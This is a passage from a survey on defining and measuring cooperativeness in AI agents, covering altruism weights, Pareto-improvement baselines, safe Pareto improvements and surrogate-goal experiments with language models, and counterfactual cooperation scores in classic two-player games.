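Altruism can shorten the average journey in a simple road network. Commuters can take a main road that always takes an hour or a shortcut that takes x hours if a fraction x of them use it. Selfish commuters all take the shortcut, because it never takes longer than the main road, and everyone spends an hour travelling. If 30% of commuters are altruists who also count the delay they cause others, they take the main road, and the average journey falls to about 47 minutes.

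In other networks, a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can produce worse congestion than selfish drivers alone, even though a population of only altruists would minimize it. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) prove that adding altruists never increases total travel time if the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side and every driver can use every route through it. When routes are restricted, the harm can be unlimited, so a company planning a fleet of altruistic self-driving cars would need to check the road network first.

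### Comparing payoffs between agents

An agent with an altruism weight adds its partner's weighted payoff to its own, but game theory gives no common unit for the two payoffs. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 10 lowers the weight Row needs to cooperate with a cooperator from 2/3 to 1/15.

Apt and Schäfer prove that their selfishness level doesn't change when everyone's payoffs are rescaled by the same factor, but it can change when only one player's payoffs are rescaled. If Row's payoffs alone are multiplied by 10, the level falls from 2 to 1/39, and the outcome it supports is the one where Row exploits Column. Inequity aversion is even more sensitive to changes in payoffs, because adding a constant to one player's payoffs can change who is ahead.

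One way to compare players' payoffs is to measure them in money, or something else that players can exchange. Willis and colleagues assume a common currency that every player values equally. This is reasonable for two firms comparing profits, but less so for a rich buyer and a poor seller, who may value a dollar very differently.

Baumann appeals to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that a Pareto-optimal policy for agents with shared beliefs maximises some fixed weighted sum of their payoffs. The theorem supports adding up weighted payoffs but does not determine the weights. Baumann also mentions measuring welfare by the product of the players' gains. The units of the players' payoffs then don't affect which outcome has the highest welfare, but they do matter when an agent with α between 0 and 1 adds that welfare to its own payoff.

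The lack of a common unit also lets partners manipulate an agent. The agent usually has to infer its partner's payoffs from what the partner says or does, so a partner that exaggerates its gains and losses tenfold can make an agent with α = 0.1 behave as if α were 1.

### What choices reveal about the weight

Even with agreed units, a tester can infer only a range of weights from a single choice. An agent that cooperates with a known cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a weight α of at least 2/3. If the players move at the same time, the inference also depends on the probability q that the agent assigns to its partner cooperating. The agent cooperates when α is at least (1 + q)/(4 − q), so a tester who sees it cooperate but doesn't know q can conclude only that α is at least 1/4.

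A tester can narrow the range of possible weights by varying how much the agent gives up relative to its partner's gain, and by removing any uncertainty about the partner. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point when its partner gains 3, but refuses when its partner gains 2. Its weight is then between 1/3 and 1/2, and offers with gains between 2 and 3 can narrow this further. Perrault and Wilder used a similar method with choices between packages of credits, and Claude Fable 5.1's answers correspond to a weight of about 1 in that setting.

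These choices have to be private and one-off, or the agent may help for its reputation. The tester should also offer them when the agent is ahead and when it is behind, because an inequity-averse agent that is ahead can look exactly like an altruist. With a guilt parameter of 2/5, it trades its own payoff against its partner's just as an altruist with α = 2/3 does. Once it falls behind, its weight on the partner's payoff becomes negative.

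### Why altruism is not cooperativeness

An agent with α above 2/3 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner defects and gets 5 while the altruist gets 0. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason. It points out that few people would deploy such an exploitable agent and asks for tendencies that produce mutual benefit even when some agents try to exploit others.

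A deeper problem is that altruism can reduce the joint payoff in repeated games, as well as the altruist's own. Two selfish agents that value the future enough can sustain cooperation by playing Grim, under which each defects forever once the other defects. An agent that puts a weight above 1/4 on the other's payoff would rather cooperate with a defector than carry out this threat. If an unconditional altruist replaces one of the selfish agents, the other has no reason to cooperate, and the total payoff falls from 6 to 5 per round.

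Defenders of altruism weights can reply that small weights are fairly safe. An agent with α = 0.1 never gives up more than 10 cents for each dollar its partner gains, and it still helps when its partner would gain much more than it would lose. It would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a negotiation it might move a delivery date that matters much more to the other side.

The limit applies to the ratio but not to the total loss. A partner that can arrange to lose $100 unless the agent pays could repeatedly extract almost $10. To prevent this, the agent would need to consider how the situation arose as well as the current payoffs.

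## Seeking outcomes that leave everyone better off

Another definition calls an agent cooperative if it looks for Pareto improvements and accepts those that others propose. A Pareto improvement never leaves the agent worse off, whereas an agent with an altruism weight may give up a great deal for its partner. Using an altruism weight also requires deciding how to compare the two players' payoffs. Pareto improvements don't require this comparison, because they stay the same whatever units the payoffs are in.

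Accepting Pareto improvements is weak evidence about an agent's motives, since a selfish agent accepts any that raise its own payoff. Changes that benefit only the partner are more informative. Suppose both players have a payoff of 3, and a change would raise only the partner's payoff, to 5. A selfish agent is indifferent, an agent with any positive altruism weight accepts, and an agent with any envy refuses because it would fall behind.

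An agent often can't leave everyone better off by acting alone. If two players are defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and only Row switches to cooperating, the payoffs go from (1, 1) to (0, 5), which leaves Row worse off. The definition therefore applies better to proposals, agreements and pairs of agents than to single moves.

### Choosing a baseline

A tester can't just check whether the players reach the Pareto frontier, because a player who exploits a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma also reaches it, at (5, 0). That outcome leaves the cooperator worse off than mutual defection would, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

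The tester therefore needs a baseline. The baseline payoffs could be those at an equilibrium, those each player can guarantee itself whatever the other does, or those the agents' default policies produce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first two options both give each player 1, but the choice between them matters more in Chicken.

| Baseline in Chicken | Payoffs | Is (3, 3) an improvement? | Is (5, 1) an improvement? |
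|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payoffs | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Equilibrium where both randomise | 1.67, 1.67 | Yes | No |
| Equilibrium where only Column swerves | 5, 1 | No | No change |
| Default policies of driving straight | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |

Guaranteed payoffs are the easiest baseline to calculate, because each player's guaranteed payoff depends only on its own payoffs. They are also very permissive. A driver can always get 1 by swerving, so a bullied driver who gets 1 is no worse off by this standard.

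An equilibrium baseline requires knowing both players' payoffs and choosing among equilibria. If each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, and no agreement looks better to both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that players may misreport their expectations. A driver can gain by claiming to expect the other to swerve, whatever it believes.

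To use default policies as the baseline, a tester has to run the agents without an agreement or work out what they would have done. This baseline also rewards bad defaults. If an agent drives straight by default, any agreement that avoids a crash counts as an improvement, including one where the other driver always swerves. A developer could make an agent look more cooperative by making its default more aggressive.

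### Compatible pairs of agents

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, use an equilibrium baseline to define when two agents are compatible. The agents play the same game for a fixed number of rounds without knowing each other's payoffs. A tester can check compatibility as follows:

1. Find the Nash equilibria of a single round.
2. Discard any equilibrium if another one gives both players strictly more. Loftin and colleagues call those that remain Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria.
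3. Compare the players' average payoffs with their payoffs in each remaining equilibrium.
4. Call the agents compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a remaining equilibrium from which neither player's average falls short by more than a small amount ε.

In the Stag Hunt, only the equilibrium with payoffs of (4, 4) remains. Two agents that always hunt hare get 3 each, so they are incompatible if ε is less than 1. The definition therefore covers this failure to cooperate, even though neither agent has exploited the other.

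Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents that always defect are compatible. Loftin and colleagues chose equilibria as their standard because they also want each agent to be consistent. A consistent agent earns nearly as much as it would have by repeating its best single action against the moves its partner actually made. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout fail this test, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 5 per round instead of 3. But the partner would have retaliated against defection, so over a long match the defector would have earned less.

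The definition also gives odd results in the other two games. In Chicken, the equilibrium where both players randomise survives step 2 because neither of the others is better for both players. The definition therefore counts two agents that crash in four ninths of rounds as compatible. In Bach or Stravinsky, the remaining equilibria have payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Two agents that take turns average 1.5 each, so whichever equilibrium the tester uses, one agent gets 0.5 less than its equilibrium payoff. Taken literally, the formula rejects turn-taking if ε is below 0.5 but accepts always going to Row's favourite. Allowing mixtures of equilibria in step 3 would fix this.

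Compatibility is a property of a pair of agents, and an agent may be compatible with members of its own group but not with outsiders. Loftin and colleagues describe agents that use their first few moves as a handshake to reveal their preferences, then play an agreed equilibrium. If each agent has two actions and the handshake lasts ten rounds, over a million openings are possible. If group members may punish a mistake indefinitely, an outsider may need to have seen about that many different examples to be sure of getting the handshake right.

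If the members are also consistent, an outsider needs to imitate them only long enough to learn what its partner wants. It then commits to a fixed mixture of actions, and a consistent partner will adapt to it. The outsider chooses the mixture so that the partner does about as well as before.

Loftin and colleagues score the outsider by its "altruistic regret", the amount by which its partner's payoff falls short of what the partner would get in the partner's least favourite Pareto-optimal equilibrium. They expect outcomes that are good for the partner to be good for the outsider too. This isn't true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an outsider that always cooperates gets a perfect score while a defecting partner exploits it.

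### When agents prefer different improvements

Two agents can both look for Pareto improvements and still fail to achieve one because they look for different ones. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players would rather meet at either concert than miss each other, but each prefers a different concert.

In the 2021 draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues study games where reasonable welfare functions are highest at different equilibria. If each player follows a different welfare function, the outcome can be worse for both. In their version of Bach or Stravinsky, the players get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. The sum of payoffs is highest when both choose Bach, and the smallest payoff is highest when both choose Stravinsky. The product is highest if they alternate between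 the two, for an average of (3, 1.5). In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all three measures are highest under mutual cooperation, so the problem doesn't arise.

The researchers trained agents for the repeated game with two methods that had produced cooperation in social dilemmas. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, an agent learns a cooperative policy and punishes departures from it. In LOLA, each agent tries to influence how its partner learns. They ran each method 40 times, then compared pairs of agents that had trained together against pairs whose members came from different runs.

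| Agents | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, maximising total payoff | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, averse to inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One agent of each of the last two kinds | Not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Agents that maximised total payoff did well when paired with their own kind, and so did agents averse to inequality. But when one of each kind met, they got nothing. A developer who tested either agent only with copies of itself would have concluded that it cooperates almost perfectly.

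An agent could instead be norm-adaptive, meaning it can follow different welfare functions depending on what its partner accepts. Stastny and colleagues sketch a protocol in which each agent first announces the welfare functions it will accept. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a function at random from the overlap. Otherwise, they use default policies.

Suppose each agent can either accept both welfare functions or insist on the one it prefers. If both are flexible, they average (3, 1.5). If only Row insists, they get (4, 1), and if only Column insists, they get (2, 2). If both insist, they get about (1.0, 0.3). This is again a game of Chicken, in which a flexible agent avoids the worst outcome, but a partner can exploit it by insisting.

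A tester can measure an agent's flexibility by pairing it with partners that insist on different welfare functions and recording how often they reach a good outcome. The tester should also include flexible partners, because an agent that always yields may behave the same against stubborn partners as one that yields only when its partner won't.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on an outcome may still be able to agree to make failure less harmful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed it into a formal theory of safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained.

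DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a general definition of a safe Pareto improvement. Let p be the policies the agents would have used by default, and f(p) the policies they use after the change f. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some set P, each agent gets at least as much from f(p) as from p. The baseline is the agents' default policies, but nobody needs to know which policies in P those are.

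In Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 version, owners delegate a game to agents without knowing how the agents will play it. The owners can change the game by changing the agents' available actions and objectives. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if every owner does at least as well as in the original, however the agents play. The theory assumes that agents never choose an action if another would be better for them whatever the others do, and that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

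DiGiovanni gives an example of the kind of failure this could prevent. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 100, each successor could have demanded either 60 or 40, and incompatible demands lead to a fight that leaves each owner with 10. (All these figures except the 60% are invented.)

| | Column demands 40 | Column demands 60 |
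|---|---|---|
| Row demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Row demands 60 | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

Committing to back down if the other side has made an incompatible demand might not help. As DiGiovanni points out, others could exploit such a commitment by demanding more.

The owners could instead agree to simulate the fight and honour the result, which would leave them with 45 each on average. But if the agents know that fighting now yields 45, each does best to demand 60 whatever the other does. A Row that would have got 60 because Column backed down now gets only 45. Making conflict cheaper is therefore not a safe Pareto improvement by itself. The owners also need to keep the agents' bargaining the same:

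1. Before any bargaining, both owners instruct their agents to replace a real fight with a simulated one.
2. They also instruct the agents to treat the simulated fight as if it were worth only 10, like a real one.
3. The agents face the same incentives as before, so they make the same demands.
4. If both demand 60, each owner gets 45 instead of 10. Otherwise the owners get what they would have got anyway.

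The owners need to be able to bind their agents and verify each other's instructions. If Row's owner secretly told its agent that a simulated fight is worth 45, that agent would have less reason to back down. The owners don't have to agree on a fair split or on how likely a fight is.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld change the payoffs without changing the agents' objectives. In their version of Chicken, Column has a third option, conceding, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never choose it because swerving is always better for Column. The players commit to letting the result of a symbolic game with the same strategic structure determine their real actions and any payments, and then they play the symbolic game.

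| Result | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the symbolic game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Row dares, Column swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Row swerves, Column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' best responses stay the same. If Row dares and Column swerves in the symbolic game, Column concedes in the real one and Row pays 3 to Column. Both can gain because conceding produces a total payoff of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6.

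This method can't help in the 60% example, where every peaceful outcome already divides the full 100. The new payoffs would have to keep both 60 and 40 the same for each player, and the only way to do that by multiplying by one constant and adding another is to leave every payoff unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that players can overcome this kind of obstacle by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the symbolic result. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in essentially every game where the total payoff varies. In randomly generated games, payments between players also made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

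### Why an agent might refuse

A change that benefits everyone if everyone adopts it may still be one that some agents refuse. DiGiovanni describes three problems:

- An agent that expects conflict to be cheap may start with higher demands.
- An agent that refuses to take part may bargain harder against those that do.
- The agents may insist on different safe Pareto improvements. One simulation might leave the owners with 50 and 40, for example, and another with 40 and 50.

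Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a list of its publications, mentions a further reason to refuse, which is to signal aggressiveness.

To address the first problem, a partner could take part only if doing so doesn't raise the agent's demands. DiGiovanni suggests two ways to make this precise. Under participation independence, the agent makes the same demands as it would if its partner had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that its partner would not take part. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its partner takes part, but only 50% if it knew from the start that the partner would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Which condition a partner should require is an open question. A tester can check either condition by rerunning an agent with a different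 partner or different information, but can't rerun the years of decisions a company made while developing it.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each program first bargains as it would without renegotiation. If this would lead to conflict with another program that also renegotiates, both propose alternatives and adopt one if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program. Each is then guaranteed the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, but no more than that.

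In the 60% example, this guarantees each owner 40, the same as giving in. But if a player can count on getting 40 after a failed negotiation, it risks nothing by demanding 60. The fallback must therefore apply only if the partner hasn't raised its demands. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The results also assume that players can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and don't expect those who refuse to take part to punish those who do.

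Safe Pareto improvements can also leave unfair demands in place. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one agent demands half of what is at stake, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but the resulting conflict doesn't involve the device. Both are far better off, but the second agent is still a bully. Being willing to adopt safe Pareto improvements is therefore not enough to make an agent cooperative.

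### Tests with language models

The most developed experiments concern surrogate goals, a kind of safe Pareto improvement for dealing with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could tell his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and Alice carried out this threat, she would lose the same $100 she would have spent on advertising, but Bob would be unharmed.

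This works only if the agent is equally likely to give in to both threats and Alice knows it. She also needs a reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni's solution is to make the harmless threat slightly cheaper. If the agent reacts to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $101 on advertising, Alice can apply the same pressure for $1 less by threatening to burn money.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often. They tried four methods:

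- They explained surrogate goals in a prompt and asked the model to adopt one.
- They trained the model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
- They used the same three steps, but trained a model specifically for the rewriting.

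The prompts were separate so that a model deciding whether to give in would not know that the threat was harmless. If it knew, it might be more willing to refuse, and Alice would go back to threatening Bob's business.

Training the model to respond directly and using a three-step approach worked about equally well, and both worked much better than a simple prompt. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects, while the other methods sometimes changed the models' behaviour in unrelated situations, such as those where money might be burned without any threat. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model by the time of publication, and the models could only give in or refuse, so the results may not carry over to open-ended bargaining. The experiments also tested only whether a model could carry out a policy its owner had chosen, not whether it would propose one itself.

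DiGiovanni's agenda, published in April 2026, plans to test what models do without such help. The proposed tests look for models that:

- endorse commitments that could rule out safe Pareto improvements later
- fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable
- misunderstand the definition after reading it
- reject a safe Pareto improvement because of faulty reasoning, or are overconfident about disputed parts of the theory
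- make a high-stakes commitment without first looking into such options, despite having the time and tools to do so

The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The agenda focuses on unambiguous mistakes, because a model may have good reasons to refuse a particular safe Pareto improvement. A test that only counted acceptances would penalise a model that refused because its partner had raised its demands.

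Few results are available so far. DiGiovanni reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements, and a benchmark under construction, but gives no scores.

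## Comparing an agent with a self-interested one in its place

An agent that proposes and accepts Pareto improvements may be doing only what a selfish agent would do. To see whether it does more, an evaluator can work out how a selfish agent would have acted in the same position and compare the results. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, base a measure on this comparison. They object that researchers often take an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach to deciding whether a sequence of actions is cooperative. The comparison has four steps:

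1. Hold the other agents' behaviour fixed. They then act as part of the environment, so the game reduces to a Markov decision process, a standard model of one decision-maker whose situation changes with its actions.
2. Solve this simpler problem for the policy that gives the agent the highest payoff. This is the selfish benchmark.
3. Compare what the agent brought about with what the benchmark would have brought about.
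4. Count only effects within a chosen stretch of time and space.

Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to many kinds of behaviour in social dilemmas and in multi-step predator-prey games. An agent that drives prey toward another hunter helps that hunter and harms the prey, so its score depends on whose payoffs the evaluator counts.

### Scores in the four games

A simple score of this kind is the payoff that others get from the agent's policy minus the payoff they would have got from the selfish benchmark:

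score = G(π, ρ) − G(b, ρ)

Here π is the agent's policy, b is the benchmark, ρ stands for the partners' policies, and G is the partners' total payoff over the chosen period.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish benchmark always defects, so defecting scores 0. Cooperating scores 3 if Column cooperates, because it raises Column's payoff from 0 to 3, and 4 if Column defects, because it raises Column's payoff from 1 to 5.

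The next table does the same for all four games. In each case Row plays something other than its selfish best move, since that move would score 0. The last column shows a variant of the score that also counts Row's own payoff.

| Game and Column's move | Selfish move | Row's move | Change for Column | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | +3 | +1 |
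| Prisoner's Dilemma, defects | Defect | Cooperate | +4 | +3 |
| Stag Hunt, hunts stag | Stag | Hare | −4 | −5 |
| Stag Hunt, hunts hare | Hare | Stag | 0 | −3 |
| Chicken, swerves | Straight | Swerve | +2 | 0 |
| Chicken, drives straight | Swerve | Straight | −5 | −6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, picks Bach | Bach | Stravinsky | −1 | −3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, picks Stravinsky | Stravinsky | Bach | −2 | −3 |

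In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row scores highest by cooperating with a defector, so the most exploitable policy gets the most credit. In the Stag Hunt, no move scores above 0. Two players who hunt stag together score 0 each, and so do two who hunt hare, even though the payoff is 4 each for stag and only 3 each for hare. Every player also scores 0 in any Nash equilibrium where each player has only one best response, because each is already doing what the self-interested benchmark would do, so the score doesn't distinguish good equilibria of this kind from bad ones.

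### What stays fixed

In repeated games, the selfish benchmark depends on whether the evaluator fixes the partner's policy or only the moves the partner happened to make. Suppose Column plays tit for tat for ten rounds, both players know which round is the last, and neither discounts later payoffs. The evaluator finds the benchmark by working backward from the last round, where a selfish Row defects and gets 5 if Column is about to cooperate. With two rounds left, Row gets 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating and then defecting, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice. Cooperating is also better in every earlier round. The benchmark therefore cooperates nine times and defects once, which leaves Column with 27 points. A Row that cooperates in all ten rounds leaves Column with 30, so its cooperativeness score is 30 − 27 = 3.

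If Column cooperates unconditionally instead, a selfish Row defects in every round and Column gets nothing. A Row that always cooperates now scores 30. The records of the two matches are identical, so an evaluator who has only the records can't tell which score is right. An evaluator who treated the recorded moves as fixed would give Row 30 in both cases. If Column was playing tit for tat, the evaluator would then be counting nine rounds of self-interest as generosity.

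The time horizon has a similar effect. If the evaluator looks only at the first round, a selfish Row defects against tit for tat, and cooperating scores 3 for that round. Over ten rounds, cooperating scores an average of 0.3 per round.

Holding the partner's policy fixed accounts for how the partner reacts during a match, but not for how it might change its policy afterwards. Suppose Column always defects but would learn to cooperate if defecting stopped benefiting it. If Row defects until Column learns to cooperate, Row scores 0, because the selfish benchmark also defects against a constant defector. A Row that cooperates anyway scores 4 per round, even though it teaches Column to keep defecting.

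An evaluator could include a partner's learning in the model, but would first need to know how the partner learns. *On The Impossibility Of Learning To Cooperate With Adaptive Partner Strategies* shows that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even when some fixed strategy would get that partner to cooperate. A self-interested benchmark trained against an unfamiliar partner may therefore never learn that cooperating would increase its own reward. It would then defect too much, and the agent under test would look more generous than it is.

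### Help that pays

The comparison gives no credit for help that is also in the agent's interest. This is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what an agent would do when helping is no longer in its interest. It is less useful to a marketplace designer, who may have worked to align helping with self-interest. Once a contract makes cooperation the selfish choice, the score of an agent that cooperated both before and after the contract falls to 0, even though its behaviour and motives have not changed.

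A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a helpful agent and a selfish one get the same score when their best moves coincide. Increasing the sacrifice that helping requires can distinguish them. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) tests whether agents trained by trial and error keep helping as this sacrifice changes. An inflexible agent would also keep helping however large the sacrifice, so the test needs a second comparison, using behaviour that affects nobody else. An agent that helps for the right reason should respond less to the size of the sacrifice when helping than when doing something morally neutral. The experiments covered only helping, so the paper draws no conclusion about why its agents helped.

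Another option is to compare the agent with no agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this baseline to train models that work on a problem together. In one arrangement, a "Thinker" passes its work to a "Solver", which answers the problem both with that work and alone. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward for the solo one. In an invented example, if the pair gets 80% of answers right and the Solver alone gets 70%, the Thinker's credit is 10 percentage points, whatever its motives. This baseline suits a team with a shared goal, but removing Row from the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves no game, so the evaluator would have to pick a default move for Row.

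People seem to consider both motive and effect when they judge whether someone helped. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg) models these judgments by combining an inference about what a person intended with a simulation of what would have happened otherwise. Pushing a box out of someone's way makes no difference if they were going to take a different route, so a score based only on outcomes would miss any intention to help.

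### Finding the selfish benchmark

An evaluator can solve small games exactly but has to approximate the benchmark in larger ones, usually by training a selfish agent. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a 2017 post about learning agents in two simulated games, suggests treating trained agents as approximations of "homo economicus", the rational agent of economics. But how selfish agents behave depends on how capable they are. Agents with a greater capacity for complex strategies cooperated more in Wolfpack, where hunting together requires close coordination, but less in Gathering, where agents collect apples and can zap each other with beams.

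An agent's score can therefore change with the benchmark's skill, even if the agent stays the same. In Gathering, a more capable benchmark would zap more, which would make an unaggressive agent look more cooperative. In Wolfpack, it would coordinate better, which would make the same agent look less cooperative. To compare scores from different laboratories, evaluators would need to use the same benchmark, or at least equally capable ones.

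Ties make the score ambiguous even in small games. A selfish agent is indifferent to a change that benefits only its partner, so a solver may have it accept or reject the change. If the change is worth 2 to the partner, an agent that accepts it scores 0 or 2, depending on which choice the solver returns for the selfish agent. The evaluator can avoid this by always breaking the selfish agent's ties against the partner, so that accepting the change scores 2.

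### Defection from a joint plan

A related definition compares an agent with a plan for the whole group instead of with a selfish agent. *What counts as defection?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the informal idea that defectors "increase their personal payoff at the expense of the group". It makes this precise with a definition that Michael Dennis proposed. Take a policy for each player and a non-negative weight for each player's payoff. A player's action is a defection if, with everyone else keeping to their policies, it has two effects:

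- The player gets more than it would by keeping to its own policy.
- The weighted sum of all the players' payoffs falls.

Cooperation means keeping to the plan despite an opportunity to defect. Nobody can defect from a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by leaving it. Defection is also impossible when all players share the same payoffs, or when one player's gain is always another's loss and their payoffs are weighted equally. A Pareto improvement is never a defection.

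If the plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation, defecting meets both conditions. But if the plan is for Row to cooperate while Column defects, Row also counts as a defector when it stops cooperating, because its payoff rises by 1 and the total payoff falls from 5 to 2. Under this definition, refusing to be exploited counts as defection unless the evaluator chooses a fairer plan.

This definition deals better with uncertainty about a partner. Suppose the plan in the Stag Hunt is for Row to hunt stag and for Column to do so with probability q. Switching to hare benefits Row if q is below 3/4 and lowers the expected total if q is above 3/8, so it counts as a defection only when q is between 3/8 and 3/4. If Column is less likely than that to hunt stag, Row can switch to hare without defecting.

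In Chicken, if both drivers plan to swerve and Row goes straight instead, the total payoff doesn't change, so with equal weights the definition doesn't count this bullying as a defection. It does if the plan gives Column even a small chance of driving straight, because Row then risks a crash.

Commenters on the post objected that the weights can be chosen freely. One imagined leaving potatoes at an absent neighbour's house and taking some milk in exchange, and asked at what ratio this stops being cooperation and becomes theft. Without an agreed way to compare payoffs, a player can always claim that the outcome matters more to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator stops counting as defection once Row's payoffs have at least 1.5 times the weight of Column's. The post's author agreed that comparing players' payoffs is a strong assumption, but replied that the definition only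 determines what counts as defection under given weights, not which weights are fair.

The objection has some force, because players may disagree about that. In Flood and Dresher's hundred-round game, mutual cooperation paid the two players unequally. The one who got less thought he should be allowed to defect occasionally to even out the totals. His partner thought they should both keep cooperating, and defected to bring him back to it. An evaluator using equal weights would side with the partner without having settled what split was fair.

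### Effects on teammates' decisions

Both comparisons require payoffs. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for cases where the evaluator can see only the agents' policies. This score, the Intended Cooperation Value, measures how an agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do next.

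Selmonaj and colleagues argue that making teammates more certain what to do can be more valuable than giving them more options. In their example, two players must both reach a target. When the first steps on a key, a lock opens on the second player's shortest path. The second player then has more moves available, and also becomes more likely to choose one particular move. If the key opened a different lock, the second player might gain only moves that don't help, but a score that counted options would still reward opening it.

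The calculation uses entropy, which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

1. Process the agents' actions one at a time, even if they chose them simultaneously.
2. Just before and just after the agent's action, calculate each later agent's certainty, which is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy of its policy.
3. Add up the changes in certainty.
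4. Average over the possible orders of action and over all time steps.

If a teammate has four moves and is equally likely to make each, the entropy of its choice is 2 bits and its certainty is 0. If the agent's action leads the teammate to choose one move with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each, the teammate's certainty rises to about 0.64 bits, and the agent gets that much credit. A second version of the score measures how similarly agents would act in each other's positions, and gives credit for actions that bring their policies closer together.

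The researchers tested the scores by comparing them with changes in the agents' estimated future rewards. In a foraging game, three agents had to surround an apple and load it simultaneously. Over 500 episodes, agents that made their teammates more certain what to do also tended to raise the estimated rewards. In a game of tag, this link did not hold between opponents. As predators approached, the prey became more certain what to do, probably because it had to flee, but its estimated rewards fell. In simulated football, certainty and estimated rewards matched only partially.

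Certainty is therefore a poor sign of cooperation outside a team with a shared goal. In Chicken, a Column player randomising as in the mixed equilibrium swerves with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 1.67. If Row visibly locks its steering wheel so that it can only go straight, Column is certain to swerve and gets 1. Row's threat receives 0.92 bits of credit out of a possible 1 for removing the uncertainty about Column's action, even though it makes Column worse off.

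Biswas, Palod and colleagues look instead at constructive interdependence, which is how much people and AI agents rely on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. This could show whether two teammates are working together or just succeeding independently. But it too assumes a shared goal, and in a mixed-motive game a player can rely heavily on a partner who is taking advantage of it.

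## Two definitions of conflict: avoidable loss and costly harm

Researchers use "conflict" to mean two different things. Some mean avoidable loss, an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than another they could have reached. Others mean costly harm, where an agent makes itself worse off by harming someone else.

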